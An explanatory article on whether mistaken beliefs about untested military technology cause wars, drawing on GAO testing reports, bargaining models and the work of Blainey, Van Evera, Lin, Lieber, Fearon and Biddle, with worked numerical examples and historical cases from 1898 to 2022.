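# Wars begun on mistaken beliefs about untested military technology

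## How a belief about an untested weapon can lead to war

Governments sometimes have to choose between war and peace before anyone knows how their newest weapons, or the other side's, will work in battle. They have relied on exercises, range trials and reports of small, distant wars, and they have often guessed wrong. Some then attacked, while others gave in to a threat that was smaller than it looked or ignored one that was real. Scholars disagree about how many wars such errors explain. In *Causes of War*, Stephen Van Evera lists false optimism about the outcome among five conditions that raise the risk of war, and the historian Geoffrey Blainey made a similar argument before him. Other scholars reply that politics and how skillfully armies use their weapons matter more than the weapons themselves. The question has come up again with military uses of artificial intelligence, which still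 have a short combat record.

### What makes a weapon untested

An untested weapon is a weapon or system that nobody has yet used in combat against an enemy able to fight back and adapt. A missile with two hundred successful launches on a range is untested, and so is a bomber that has flown only against villages with no anti-aircraft guns or fighter planes to protect them. An army may also have used its radios, tanks and aircraft separately in battle and still not know what happens when it sends them all forward together. Testing is also a matter of degree. The first week of a real war shows what a weapon does to an enemy it surprises, but a month later the same enemy may have found a countermeasure, such as jamming or a change of tactics.

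Armed forces know that a weapon may perform differently in battle than on a test range. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, distinguishes three kinds of testing. Developmental testing checks a design before production, live-fire testing examines whether a system survives hits and destroys its targets, and operational testing is defined in US law, in *Title 10 US Code*, as a field test under realistic combat conditions of equipment meant for typical military users.

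Such tests may not closely resemble combat. GAO's *Quality of DOD Operational Testing and Reporting* (1988) examined the operational tests of six American systems, including the Tomahawk cruise missile, the Aquila reconnaissance drone and the air-defence system of a new destroyer. In four of the six, the operators were not typical, mostly because they came from a pool with unusual skill or experience (so-called "golden crews"). Contractors helped to maintain equipment that soldiers would have to repair alone in the field. All six tests put too little strain on the equipment, because testers left out much or all of the jamming or chose targets that were hotter, slower or less well camouflaged than real ones. In one test the necessary weather data came from a telephone call to the target area. In all five tests with enough information to judge the mock enemy, it fell short of the enemy in the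 Pentagon's own threat assessments. Sometimes it was technically backward or too small, and sometimes it was absent for part of the test.

GAO concluded that these tests made weapons look better than they would in combat. The auditors judged this by comparing the tests with Pentagon rules and threat papers. They did not watch the six systems fight, and six conventional systems are a small sample. They also granted that time, money and safety made some of the shortfalls unavoidable, so better management can narrow the gap between trial and battle but cannot close it. Policy does not always help to narrow it. GAO reported that in May 2025 the US defense secretary ordered staff cuts at the office that oversees operational tests, and that in November he called for less test oversight so that new weapons would reach the troops faster.

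Crews in a war are tired and frightened, and they make mistakes that rested volunteers in a trial do not. In *On War* (1832), the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used the word "friction" for the many small mishaps that reduce performance. In the translation quoted in The Dupuy Institute's *Human Factors In Warfare*, friction roughly covers "the factors that distinguish real war from war on paper". He argued that every part of the military machine consists of individuals, any of whom can cause a delay.

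Fatigue and damage hurt complex weapons most because more steps have to succeed. Suppose a missile strike succeeds only if a radar finds the target, a radio passes on the message, a crew reads it correctly, the launcher works and the missile steers accurately. If each of these five steps has a 90% chance of success, and failures are independent, the strike succeeds 59% of the time. If fatigue and damage lower each chance to 80%, it succeeds only 33% of the time. A test of the missile alone would not reveal failures in the other four steps.

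A careful tester can guess at the effect of tiredness or dust, but an adaptive enemy is harder to allow for, because it looks for the weakest of the five links and attacks that one. Trials can also underestimate a weapon. A device that disappoints in trials because its crews are clumsy and nobody has worked out how to use it may turn out to be devastating.

### Who forms the belief

Ministers usually rely on a general staff, the officers who plan a country's wars in peacetime, to judge what a weapon can do. These officers also decide which units will move where and on what day, so if they expect a new gun to win a battle in a week, they will build a timetable around that week. Ministers who receive the timetable can't easily see that it depends on a belief about the gun.

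Doctrine is an armed force's official teaching on how to fight. Its instructions for using an untested weapon amount to guesses. Before any tank has faced a serious anti-tank gun, for example, someone has to specify how far apart tanks should drive. Two armies with the same weapon can therefore expect quite different things of it.

Beliefs about single weapons add up to a belief about the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack compared with defending, with the weapons and methods of the time. Most of the literature treats an advantage for the attacker as dangerous, since it rewards striking first and makes neighbours afraid of one another. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) disputes part of this. In its model, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best where defence is very strong. They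 do worst in the middle of the range, where they must arm heavily to deter an attack, and somewhat better where attack is very easy, because wars there are likely but tend to be smaller, quicker and cheaper. This result concerns the actual balance, but until a new weapon has been used in war, governments have only their opinions about the balance to act on.

### Two errors and a threshold

A government can be wrong about who will win a war, or right about that but wrong about how long the war will last and how much money and how many lives it will take. Both mistakes are forms of false optimism, the belief before a war that victory is easier or more likely than the evidence warrants. One form is the short-war illusion, the mistaken expectation that the fighting will be decided within weeks or months.

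A simple sum separates the two. Let *p* be the attacker's chance of winning, *V* the value of winning, *C* the cost of the war and *S* the value of staying at peace. Attack pays if

*p* × *V* − *C* > *S*.

Take *V* = 100, *C* = 40 and *S* = 20. War and peace are worth the same when *p* = (20 + 40) / 100 = 0.6, so a government that cares only about the average result should attack only if its chance of winning is better than 0.6. Suppose the true chance is 0.5. War is then worth 50 − 40 = 10, less than the 20 from peace. But the general staff believes in a new weapon and therefore puts the chance at 0.75. War now appears to be worth 75 − 40 = 35, so the government attacks.

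The same government could also judge its chances accurately, at *p* = 0.5, and be wrong only about cost. If it thinks the weapon will end the war in a few weeks at a cost of 10, war appears to be worth 50 − 10 = 40, twice the value of peace, and it again attacks. Underestimating the cost has lowered the threshold from 0.6 to 0.3. Such a government can admit that it may well lose and still want to fight, so a leader's papers can be full of doubts about victory even when a mistaken belief about the weapon led to the war.

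Two small errors can also combine to cause a war that neither would cause alone. If the government believes *p* = 0.58 and knows the true cost, war is worth 58 − 40 = 18 and it stays at peace. If it knows the true odds but puts the cost at 35, war is worth 50 − 35 = 15 and it stays at peace. If it makes both mistakes, war is worth 58 − 35 = 23 and it goes to war. One untested weapon can easily produce both errors, since officers who expect it to win the war commonly expect it to win quickly, and therefore at a lower cost.

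### Why the two sides do not strike a deal

The sum explains why a government might find war attractive, but it leaves out that the other side could offer concessions, which would raise *S*. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) centres on this omission. Both sides lose something by fighting, so if the issue can be divided, there should be a settlement that both prefer to war.

He imagines two players who must divide $100. Either can instead go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth an average of 50 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. But if each is certain of winning, each expects war to be worth 100 − 20 = $80. No bargain is possible, because $100 can't be split to give both players at least $80.

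Extending Fearon's example shows how much overconfidence it takes to rule out a deal. A player who rates his chances of winning at 0.7 will hold out for 70 − 20 = $50, so two equally confident players have no split they can both accept once each rates his chances above 0.7. If both correctly judge their chances at 0.5 but expect the war to cost each of them $5 rather than $20, each holds out for $45, which leaves a narrow range of acceptable splits. Underestimating the cost does not by itself rule out a deal between these two players, but it means that much less overconfidence is enough to do so. At $5 apiece, two players who each rate their chances at 0.56 want $51 each, which is more than the $100 available.

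Fearon lists three reasons why two governments might judge the odds so differently: emotional bias, honest disagreement among analysts about what new technologies and tactics will do, and private information. He argues that only private information fits a strict definition of rationality, because two fully rational observers with the same facts should reach the same estimate. He attributes honest disagreement to the limits of human reasoning in a complicated world. An untested weapon makes such disagreement worse because there is no combat record to settle it.

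Private information is also a problem. A government with an effective secret weapon could in principle win concessions without a fight by showing it to the enemy, but the demonstration would help the enemy find a countermeasure. If the weapon is poor, the government has good reason to exaggerate what it can do. Both sides know these incentives, so they discount each other's claims.

### When somebody other than the attacker is wrong

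A defender's mistake alone can lead to war if it dismisses a weapon that works. In the earlier example, where the government has *V* = 100, *C* = 40 and *S* = 20, its neighbour might doubt reports of the new weapon and leave the frontier thinly held. The attacker's true chance of winning would then rise from 0.5 to 0.7. Judging this correctly, it would attack because war was worth 30 to it, more than *S*.

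A government may also fear a weapon that cannot do what its makers claim. Usually this fear discourages it from going to war. If it thinks enemy bombers would raise the cost of war from 40 to 80, even a 0.9 chance of victory makes war worth only 10, and it may give up things it could have kept. But if the weapon is still some years off, the same fear can lead the government to attack. A government that expects to be helpless once the weapon arrives places a low value on the peace until then. If *S* falls from 20 to 5, an attack worth 10 at the true odds and cost becomes the better choice. Van Evera, in *What Were They Thinking?*, counts false pessimism as well as false optimism among the causes of war, but grants that misperception sometimes keeps the peace.

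An outside power may see no point in sending arms if it expects the attacker to win within days, or no hurry if it expects the defender to manage alone. Either misjudgement delays help. If the attacker foresees the delay, it will expect an easier war when deciding whether to attack.

A government can hold a false belief about a weapon and go to war without the belief having caused the war. If it thinks that peace means ruin and values peace at −10, it would attack even at the true odds, where war is worth 10, so overrating its new weapon does not change its decision. Defeat does not prove that the belief was false, either, because a government that correctly puts its chances at 0.75 will still lose one time in four. To attribute a war to a mistaken belief about a weapon, a historian has to show that the leaders held the belief, that the evidence of their own time was against it, and that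 they would have chosen differently without it. Archives are fairly good evidence of what leaders believed but much weaker evidence of what they would otherwise have done, and many of the disputes over the following cases are about this second question.

| Year | Weapon | Who believed what | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1898 | Magazine rifles and quick-firing guns | Jan Bloch, a Warsaw financier, forecast a long and ruinous deadlock | Trench warfare set in on the Western Front in 1914 |
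| 1914 | The same weapons, with heavier artillery | Many soldiers and ministers spoke of a decision within months; historians dispute how many meant it | The war lasted more than four years |
| 1930s | The bomber | British and French leaders feared the rapid ruin of their cities | Both gave way over Czechoslovakia in 1938 and went to war in 1939 |
| 1940 | Tanks working with aircraft and radio | French commanders expected time to bring up reserves; some German officers expected to deny it to them | France sought an armistice within six weeks |
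| 1941–43 | The American Mark 14 torpedo | The US Navy thought it ready for war | Many torpedoes ran too deep or failed to explode |
| 1973 | Soviet-made anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles | Israeli commanders knew of them and expected to master them | Israel lost many tanks and aircraft in the first days, then recovered |
| 1991 onwards | Precision munitions | American leaders came to expect short wars | The Gulf War ended in six weeks; later wars, up to those with Iran, gave less clear results |
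| 2022 | Russia's modernised forces | Moscow and many Western analysts expected a quick Russian victory | Kyiv held, and the war went on for years |

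## The view that false hopes about new weapons are a main cause of war

Geoffrey Blainey's *The Causes of War* was first published in 1973, with a third edition in 1988 and a fourth in 2025. Blainey, an Australian historian, studied how the international wars since 1700 began and concluded that they usually began with a disagreement about strength. If two governments agree on which is stronger, the weaker gives way without a fight. If each thinks itself the stronger, as with Fearon's two overconfident players, no settlement satisfies both. They fight to find out which is stronger, and peace returns once both accept the result. Kirkus Reviews' notice of the first edition quotes his description of war as "a dispute about measurements". Isegoria's *War* (2014), a blog post about the book, quotes him calling war "the most reliable and most objective test" of power.

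In *The Paradoxes of War*, a review of the newest edition of Blainey's book, Lehmann quotes its thesis that "most nations entered wars with an unjustified degree of optimism". Blainey also denies that wars are accidents. In his view, governments choose war but do not intend its length, the bloodshed or their defeat.

A government can lose a war without having misjudged its chances, but if both governments put their own chances of winning above one half, at least one of them is wrong, whoever wins. Simon & Schuster's summary of the 2025 edition also describes a milder pattern, in which one side expected to win and the other expected only to avoid defeat. Those expectations still conflict, though the second side is much less optimistic than the first.

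In the preface to the third edition, Blainey says that his conclusions would collapse if one major part failed. Critics had offered Japan in 1941 as a case that would break the argument, and he added a chapter on the Pacific war to answer them. Van Evera agrees that Japan's leaders were not confident of victory. They saw some chance of winning a quick war and hoped that the United States would settle after early defeats. Japan therefore fits poorly with a theory about confidence in winning. It fits better if the error was about how long and how hard the Americans would fight.

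### Illusions of victory and illusions of cheap war

Van Evera distinguishes these two errors. Illusions of victory are misjudgements of military strength, of will and of what allies will do. Illusions of cheap war cover every way of underestimating a war's losses, including a poor grasp of new technology. One of his examples is a military commentator who underrated a new weapon and so made war seem less destructive. In 1946 the commentator said that the atomic bombs of the previous year, if dropped on New York, might have done no more damage to property than broken windows.

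Van Evera claims that false optimism is "not necessary for war, but is nearly necessary", and that some false optimism about relative strength preceded every major war since 1740. He considers the other four conditions he links to war, such as easy conquest, rare in reality, though governments often believe they exist, whereas false optimism is common. In 1904 a Russian staff officer expected the Japanese to run away if the Russians threw their caps at them. In 1950 the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung assured Stalin that his army could win the war in three days.

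Overconfidence can also cause a war that nobody has decided to start. A government that believes itself much stronger than its opponent assumes the opponent knows this, and treats its threats as bluff. When China warned in October 1950 that it would enter the Korean War, the American commander, Douglas MacArthur, called the warning blackmail. He reasoned that the Chinese foreign minister must realise how much stronger the Americans were in the air, on land and at sea. Chinese armies then attacked and drove his forces back.

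Van Evera's comparison with peace is weak because he surveyed thirty wars and no peaceful crises. Armies always contain boastful officers, so finding them in the years when war broke out does not show that optimism was more common then. He grants that he did not systematically measure optimism in peacetime, and he relies on a general reading of history to judge that it is less common then. His few peacetime examples support this judgement. In the British naval panics of the mid-nineteenth century and the American fears of a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" in the 1950s, people overrated the other side. He also does not test false optimism with the formal case studies that he uses for first-strike advantages, shifts of power and easy conquest.

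Statistical studies can partly remedy this problem by including pairs of states that stayed at peace. The Chicago Policy Review describes a study of secret alliances, which can lead a state to overrate its chances because it does not know who will help its enemy. Mutual optimism raised the likelihood of conflict from 2.7% to 4.3%. On another measure, when the sum of the two sides' expected chances of victory rose from 0.8 to 1.3, the likelihood rose from 2.6% to 3.1%. The effect is in the direction Blainey and Van Evera expect, but conflict remained unlikely even when both sides were optimistic. The study concerns hidden allies, and hidden weapons may have a different effect.

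### Confidence that comes after commitment

In *The Rubicon Theory of War* (2011), Dominic Johnson and Dominic Tierney offer a psychological reason why confidence should peak just before fighting starts. The theory is named after the river that Julius Caesar crossed in 49 BC, after which he could not turn back. Psychologists distinguish a deliberative mindset, in which people weigh whether to do something, from an implemental one, in which they plan how to do it. In laboratory experiments, people in the implemental mindset judged themselves and their prospects more favourably and overestimated their control over events that depended partly or wholly on chance. Johnson and Tierney argue that leaders switch to this mindset once they believe war is coming, even if they have not chosen it. They then become more optimistic about their prospects without any new information, and more willing to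 adopt risky plans. The main example is the outbreak of war in 1914.

The switch would matter a good deal for new weapons, because officers would go from asking whether they work to asking how many they have and where to put them.

Their argument both supports and complicates the optimism thesis. Confidence that appears after a government has committed itself to war cannot explain the commitment, but it can still spoil a last attempt at a settlement or lead to a reckless opening campaign. Several of the boasts that Van Evera collects date from the eve of a war or its first days, when, on this theory, everyone is more hopeful than a month before. To show that optimism caused a war, a historian needs documents written earlier.

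### Why new weapons should make the error worse

Neither Blainey nor Van Evera proposes a theory of weapons. Van Evera lists rapid military change and secrecy among the sources of false optimism, along with nationalist myths about the enemy's cowardice. Most of his examples concern contempt for foreign soldiers or misplaced hopes of support from allies, and few involve a new weapon. The claim that untested weapons are especially dangerous extends his general argument.

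An untested weapon has no combat record to settle disputes about it, so each general staff relies on its own trials and assumptions. Secrecy makes this worse. A cautious government that saw its enemy equally willing to fight would ask what the enemy knew, but a government with a secret weapon can assume the enemy is confident only because the enemy has not heard of the weapon. Secrecy also stops the people at home who are most likely to find faults, such as rival services and independent engineers, from examining the weapon.

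The people who run the trials often want the weapon, and GAO's review of American operational tests showed how much hand-picked crews and weak mock enemies can make a weapon look better than it is. The evidence is biased even before the trials. Lin (2026), in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, observes that a weapons programme seldom exists unless somebody had an encouraging early result. The first evidence an official sees is therefore usually favourable, and people who dislike ambiguity tend to keep their first conclusion.

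In *Technological Optimism and the Imagined Future*, Regens, Uttley and Vandepeer describe a common belief that a new weapon is different in kind and will be devastating and decisive, especially if it surprises the enemy. They found that since the First World War, new weapons have more often disrupted an enemy temporarily than changed warfare permanently. They suggest that planners underestimate an enemy's ability to recover if given time. Their categories are loose, and deciding which weapons "transformed" war is partly subjective.

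Planners who don't account for the enemy's response commit what Lin calls the fallacy of the last move, the belief that one new weapon will bring a permanent, decisive advantage. Lin traces the term to the physicist and arms-control negotiator Herbert York in 1969. His main example is MIRV, the technology for sending several warheads on one missile to separate targets. The United States deployed it in the early 1970s to offset Soviet missile numbers and missile defences, assuming that nobody would match American miniaturisation for a generation. The Soviet Union soon built its own version, and its missiles could each carry more warheads because they could lift more weight.

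Both sides ended up less safe because each now had a reason to fire first in a crisis. Suppose each has 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 100 missiles destroys 50 silos and has none left. If each carries five, the attacker can destroy all 100 silos with 40 missiles and keep 60 in reserve.

### Lin on the sources of optimism

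Lin sorts the causes of American over-optimism into psychological, cultural and organisational ones. Much of the psychology is a double standard of proof, in which people believe good news if the evidence allows it but bad news only if the evidence forces them to. People also judge by the information in front of them. When a briefing on a missile interceptor shows successful intercepts, for example, the audience may not think about the decoys that the test left out.

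The cultural part is the American armed forces' "can-do" ethos and many Americans' belief that radar and the atomic bomb had won the Second World War. Historians dispute how much either contributed, but the belief survived. Lin quotes Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, who argued that strategic missile defence was so desirable that solutions to its problems would turn up. The programme cost tens of billions of dollars and put no weapon into service.

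People in organisations also have a motive to say things they may not believe. A programme manager competes with other programmes for money, and admitting defects could end his own. Lin points out that an outsider can't distinguish a manager who has persuaded himself from one who is bluffing, and that the effect on the institution may be the same. The difference matters to historians, because a memo written as a bluff is poor evidence of what anyone believed.

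Lin adopts Amara's Law, the futurist Roy Amara's rule that people overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run, rather than concluding that new weapons generally disappoint. Many people doubted satellite navigation in the 1970s, and its portable receivers still weighed eight kilograms at the start of the 1991 Gulf War. American forces now worry that they depend on it too much. A government may therefore overrate a new weapon and then, after some disappointments, overlook it when an enemy has made it work.

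### From buying a weapon to starting a war

All of this is about procurement. Lin explains why the United States pays for weapons that fall short. He comes closest to discussing the outbreak of war when he remarks, drawing on Johnson's work, that hubris can lead to miscalculation and unnecessary conflict. None of his main examples of disappointment started a war. The US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on an electromagnetic gun before cancelling it in 2021, and the mistake over MIRV led to more warheads.

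Lin's evidence supports a theory of war only if the programme office's optimism reaches the war plan and then affects a leader's estimate of his chances. It may not, because ministers may discount sales talk and a staff may prefer to plan around weapons that it trusts. Competition for budgets also gives a service reason both to praise its new weapon and to exaggerate the enemy. In 1961 the US Army's head of research told Congress that no competent technical person he knew questioned any part of the Nike Zeus missile defence. He was speaking at the end of the missile-gap scare, when Americans had been badly overrating Soviet missile forces. The combined effect of such confidence and fear on the willingness to go to war is unknown.

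Lin's account is thus good evidence that governments form mistaken beliefs about weapons, and weak evidence that those beliefs cause wars. That link has to come from the history of particular decisions. If false hopes about new weapons are a main cause of war, the record should have these features:

- Before the decision, and in private, leaders gave the weapon as a reason to expect victory or a low price. Speeches to departing troops count for little.
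- The two sides' estimates conflicted, and the conflict was about what the weapon would do. A quarrel over whether an ally would fight supports Blainey without supporting the narrower claim about weapons.
- Hopes ran higher before wars than in comparable crises that ended peacefully, and higher for new weapons than for familiar ones.
- Somebody with access to the same facts, but no stake in the weapon, expected less of it. Otherwise the leaders were unlucky and had made no avoidable mistake.
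- Once battle had shown what the weapon could do, the disappointed side became readier to settle. If it fought on for years with its illusions gone, something else was keeping the war going, and may have helped to start it.

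## The view that politics and the use of weapons matter more than the weapons

Some scholars doubt that misjudged weapons explain many wars, even if such misjudgements are common. Keir Lieber, a political scientist, argues that leaders go to war for political reasons, and others add that leaders often know how badly a war may turn out. Stephen Biddle, who studies land warfare, argues that results in battle depend mainly on force employment, the way troops use their weapons. If Biddle is right, planners who fully understood a new gun could still have failed to predict how a war would go.

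### Choosing war at the true odds

A government can have reasons to go to war that don't depend on a mistake about weapons. It may fear a rival that is growing stronger, need a success abroad to survive at home, or prefer a gamble to slow decline.

Fearon's 1995 article explains how a rival's growth can lead to war even when both governments know the odds, because a rising state cannot bind itself to be generous later. Suppose two states have $100 a year to divide for two years, war costs each of them $20, and the winner takes everything from then on. This year the declining state has a 0.7 chance of winning, so war is worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = $120 to it. Next year its chance will be 0.3 and war will be worth 0.3 × 100 − 20 = $10, so its rival will have no reason to offer it more than $10. Even if the declining state gets the whole $100 this year, peace brings it only $110, so it attacks now.

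A leader may also go to war for domestic reasons, even if he judges the odds accurately, because his stakes differ from his country's. A leader who expects a revolt if he backs down has little to gain from peace.

In *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000), Lieber examined railways, the artillery and small arms of the later nineteenth century, the tank and nuclear weapons, and concluded that "perceptions of a technological balance have little effect on the likelihood of war". His book *War and the Engineers* covers the same four technologies. According to Pavelec's review of the book (2009), railways and tanks increase mobility, which should favour attackers, while small arms and nuclear weapons increase firepower, which should favour defenders. Lieber considers military and political outcomes separately, so a weapon could affect how a war is fought without making anyone more or less willing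 to start one.

According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, *War and the Engineers* found that defenders could use mobility as well as attackers could. Attackers could also overcome firepower, by taking cover in conventional war and by brinkmanship in the nuclear age. The book found little evidence that technology by itself had ever made rivalry between states better or worse. Rivalry depended instead on whether the balance of power offered a chance to gain influence.

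In that review, Damon Coletta thinks Lieber mostly succeeds but objects that he separates equipment from doctrine. Lieber does so because equipment is easier to measure and because powerful armed forces quickly learn to make the best use of what they have. The second reason is doubtful for an untested weapon, whose owners have yet to learn its best use. Coletta also points out that Lieber does not address Van Evera's argument on its own terms, which include the way some weapons encourage over-optimism. Lieber's conclusion is about the general belief that technology favours attackers, which is different from the belief that one's own new gun will win the war.

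In *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, Blagden (2021) offers a different reply, that military technology and geography determine whether a government can pursue its political aims by attacking. For example, a ruler who wants to seize an island still needs ships that can land an army there.

Those who stress false optimism can accept the example of the declining state but question its estimates. If its true chance of winning this year is 0.6, war is worth 0.6 × 200 − 20 = $100, which is less than the $110 it could get from peace, so a deal is possible. If its general staff trusts a new weapon and reports 0.7, war appears to be worth $120 and the government attacks. The motive is still fear of decline, but the government would not have acted on it without the error. The fear may also be mistaken, since it rests on a forecast of what the rival will be able to do with weapons it may not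 have built yet.

Even a minister who writes that war is a leap in the dark may underestimate the risk. In *What can international relations theory learn from the origins of World War I?*, Lebow (2014) draws on recent historical work to argue that leaders tend to exaggerate both the constraints on them and their ability to predict events and control risks.

### Fearon's comparison of two periods

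Van Evera (1998) claims in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that war is "far more likely" when conquest is easy. In a draft paper, *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon (1997) checked this claim against the wars of the European great powers and found almost the opposite.

Fearon judged how easy attack was in each period by the wars that states fought in it. He took long wars of attrition with few decisive battles as a sign that defence was strong, and short, decisive wars as a sign that attack was strong. He did not add up the weapons themselves, because nobody knows how to weigh the speed that railways gave to armies against the firepower of breech-loading rifles. One invention can also make attack more attractive to one state and defence more attractive to another.

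He compared 1648–1789 with 1815–1913, using figures from a data set by the political scientist Jack Levy. He left out the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars and the First World War because each radically changed what people at the time thought attackers could do.

| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars with at least one great power | 32 (0.22 a year) | 18 (0.18 a year) |
| Median length of those wars | 4 years | Under 10 months |
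| Average great-power battle deaths in them | 152,070 | 38,620 |
| Wars with great powers on both sides | 20 (0.14 a year) | 4 (0.04 a year) |

In the earlier period, armies spent much of their time besieging fortified towns. An invader who bypassed a fortress left his supply line exposed, and one who stopped to take it could spend a whole summer doing so. After Napoleon, larger and more willing armies moved faster and could win a war in a few battles. By Fearon's measure, attack had become easier, yet great powers fought each other less than a third as often. Bressler and colleagues would expect wars in such a period to be quick and small, as these mostly were, but they would also expect war to be likely.

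Fearon argues that war is a bigger gamble when attack is strong. In the eighteenth century a king who lost a war lost some money and perhaps a border town, but after Napoleon an enemy army might take his capital. Fearon calls this spread of possible results military variance and illustrates it with a state that fears ruin more than it desires conquest. The state's satisfaction is the square root of the share of the region it controls. If total victory and total defeat are equally likely, its expected satisfaction from war is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, the same as from holding a quarter of the region in peace. If a stalemate that leaves it with half the region is a third equally likely result, the figure rises to (1 + 0 + 0.71) / 3 = 0.57, the same as from holding about a third. A state facing the all-or-nothing war will therefore accept less in negotiations, which leaves more room for a deal.

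The fate of governments after wars gives this some support. Fearon reports that between 1648 and the French Revolution no great-power monarch lost his throne to an enemy or to a revolt at home after a war. He also cites a study of 1815–1975, in which 29.5% of governments that lost a war fell violently during it or within three years. The figure was 44% for governments that had started the war they lost. Leaders who face such risks have strong personal reasons to be careful about the odds.

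The finding is suggestive but far from conclusive. Four great-power wars are a very small sample, and much besides warfare changed after 1815, including the diplomatic settlement and the grounds on which monarchs claimed to rule. The wars may also have been short partly because careful leaders started only those they expected to finish quickly. Fearon also reports evidence that military technology matters. Nuclear weapons make conquest very hard, and the great powers have not fought each other directly since these weapons spread. States also mostly fight neighbours, whom they can reach easily. In 59 of the 67 wars between states since 1815, the two sides shared a border or had less than 150 miles of water between them. He concludes that, apart from nuclear weapons, military technology usually matters less than other causes of war.

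Fearon points to the peace of 1890–1914, which is the hardest of his examples to reconcile with the view that beliefs about new weapons cause wars. Historians generally think that faith in attack was at its height in those years, yet the European great powers did not fight one another. Fearon suggests that this faith made leaders cautious, because they expected the loser of a big war to lose everything. If so, a general staff that promises a quick, decisive war may frighten a government as much as encourage it.

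This is compatible with Blainey's argument. A leader who thinks that whoever attacks will win, and that the enemy may well attack first, is afraid rather than optimistic in Blainey's sense. The optimism thesis requires both governments to expect to do well, and a general belief that attackers win doesn't guarantee that.

### The modern system

Biddle's objection is about forecasting. Biddle, in *Military Power* (2004), starts from the fact that by 1914 firepower had made it suicidal for massed troops to move in the open. Later weapons have mainly increased the distance at which exposure is fatal. Troops can still advance under such fire if they expose themselves less, and since 1918 the best armies have done this with a set of methods that Biddle calls the modern system. For an attacker it works roughly like this:

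1. Soldiers move through cover, which stops bullets, and concealment, which hides them. Woods, buildings and folds in the ground provide both.
2. Good cover comes in small, scattered patches, so the troops disperse among them. A single shell then hits few people.
3. Dispersed troops can't advance in one line on one order. Small units move independently, and their junior leaders choose the route and the moment.
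4. Some open ground always remains between the patches. While one unit crosses it, others fire at the defenders to keep their heads down, which soldiers call suppression.
5. Infantry, tanks and artillery work together, because each has weaknesses that the others can make good. Infantry can search a wood but has no armour, tanks can cross ground under machine-gun fire but see poorly, and artillery can suppress from far away but cannot hold a village.

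Defenders also hide and disperse. They build positions one behind another over several kilometres and keep reserves in the rear. An attacker who breaks through the front line has to keep fighting as his troops tire and move beyond the range of their own artillery, while the defender's reserves arrive. Neither side can be strong everywhere, so each has to choose where to concentrate its forces and risk weakness elsewhere.

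Many armies never master this. It takes long training, and the state must trust sergeants and lieutenants to make decisions, which rulers who fear their own armies may refuse to do. Defence in depth may also mean giving up towns near the border. Biddle argues that the gap between armies that can fight this way and those that cannot has widened as weapons have become deadlier. When both armies can fight this way, results have changed surprisingly little over the past century.

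A hypothetical example shows why facts about the weapon are not enough. Suppose a gun hits 2% of the exposed attackers every second. Attackers who spend 60 seconds in the open lose about 70% of their number, but if cover and suppression reduce this to 10 seconds, they lose about 18%. If a better gun doubles the rate to 4%, these losses rise to about 91% and 34%. Well-handled troops facing the new gun therefore still lose a smaller share than badly handled troops facing the old one. Even if a range trial established the 4% exactly, planners could not tell from it whether the gun would stop an attack.

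Biddle turned his argument into a mathematical model and tested it with battle studies, statistics on twentieth-century wars and battles, and computer simulations. For the battle studies he chose cases in which equipment and numbers pointed to one result and force employment to another. In Operation Michael, in March 1918, the Germans attacked the British in northern France with much the same kinds of weapons that had produced years of deadlock. They used many of the new methods against a defence that was too shallow, and broke through. In Operation Goodwood, in July 1944, the British attacked in Normandy with hundreds of tanks, heavy bombers and superior numbers, and a deep German defence stopped them. Both results were the opposite of what equipment and numbers suggested. The third case is the 1991 Gulf War. He reports that the standard measures of military strength used by political scientists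 predict the results of real wars no better than a coin toss.

Three battles are a small sample, although Biddle chose hard cases. The argument also risks circularity, because a historian who knows who won can easily find skill on the winning side. Biddle limits his claims to fairly intense land wars for control of territory, so his evidence has little bearing on torpedoes or the bombing of cities.

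His argument is also partly compatible with the optimism thesis. He remarks that if Europeans had foreseen the trench stalemate, the war of 1914 might never have happened. He also warns that planners who count only equipment will be overconfident against poorly equipped but skilful enemies, and needlessly cautious against clumsy ones with modern weapons. These errors are false optimism and false pessimism, and both come from misjudging force employment. A supporter of Van Evera can add that some aspects of force employment are visible in peacetime, since foreign observers can watch manoeuvres and see whether lieutenants make decisions or wait for orders. It is much harder to predict what an enemy will have learned after a month of fighting.

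Lieber leaves doctrine out because he assumes that powerful armed forces soon find the best use for their equipment, but Biddle presents evidence that many armies do not. If Biddle is right, governments could easily misjudge what their weapons will do.

### Crises missing from the list

Even a fully accurate collection of wars that began with mistaken beliefs about weapons can prove little, because it leaves out wars in which leaders judged the weapons correctly. It also leaves out crises in which leaders misjudged the weapons but stayed at peace, sometimes because of the mistake, as when a government overrates its enemy's weapon and gives way.

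Suppose that in 160 of 200 crises at least one government is falsely optimistic about a new weapon, and in the other 40 none is. If a fifth of each group ends in war, false optimism has no effect on the chance of war. But there will be 32 wars with false optimism and 8 without, so a historian who studies only the wars will find it in 80% of them and may well call it a leading cause of war. To discover that it had no effect, the historian would also have to study the crises that ended peacefully.

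A related problem arises when a theory is tested on a historical case that helped to inspire it, which Levy and Vasquez warn against in *The Outbreak of the First World War*. Fearon makes this complaint about the literature on offence and defence, in which scholars drew many of their hypotheses from 1914 and then used 1914 as their main test. A theory built to fit one war will fit that war, so most of the evidence for it has to come from other cases.

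Fearon cites figures showing that great powers won slightly more than half of the wars they started before 1800, 73.6% in the nineteenth century, and 66.7% from 1900 to 1991. Most of the later attackers were right to expect victory, though they may have badly misjudged the losses it would involve. The figures cover only wars that leaders decided to start, so they don't measure how accurate leaders' estimates were in the crises where they held back.

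Van Evera has a partial answer. He claims that false optimism is nearly necessary for war, and that claim can be tested on wars alone, by looking for wars that began without it. Peaceful crises don't count against it. But a necessary condition can explain very little. Every fire needs oxygen, yet oxygen doesn't explain why one house burned and its neighbour did not. Similarly, if governments are falsely optimistic most of the time, false optimism will be present at nearly every war but will explain little about why some crises led to war and others did not.

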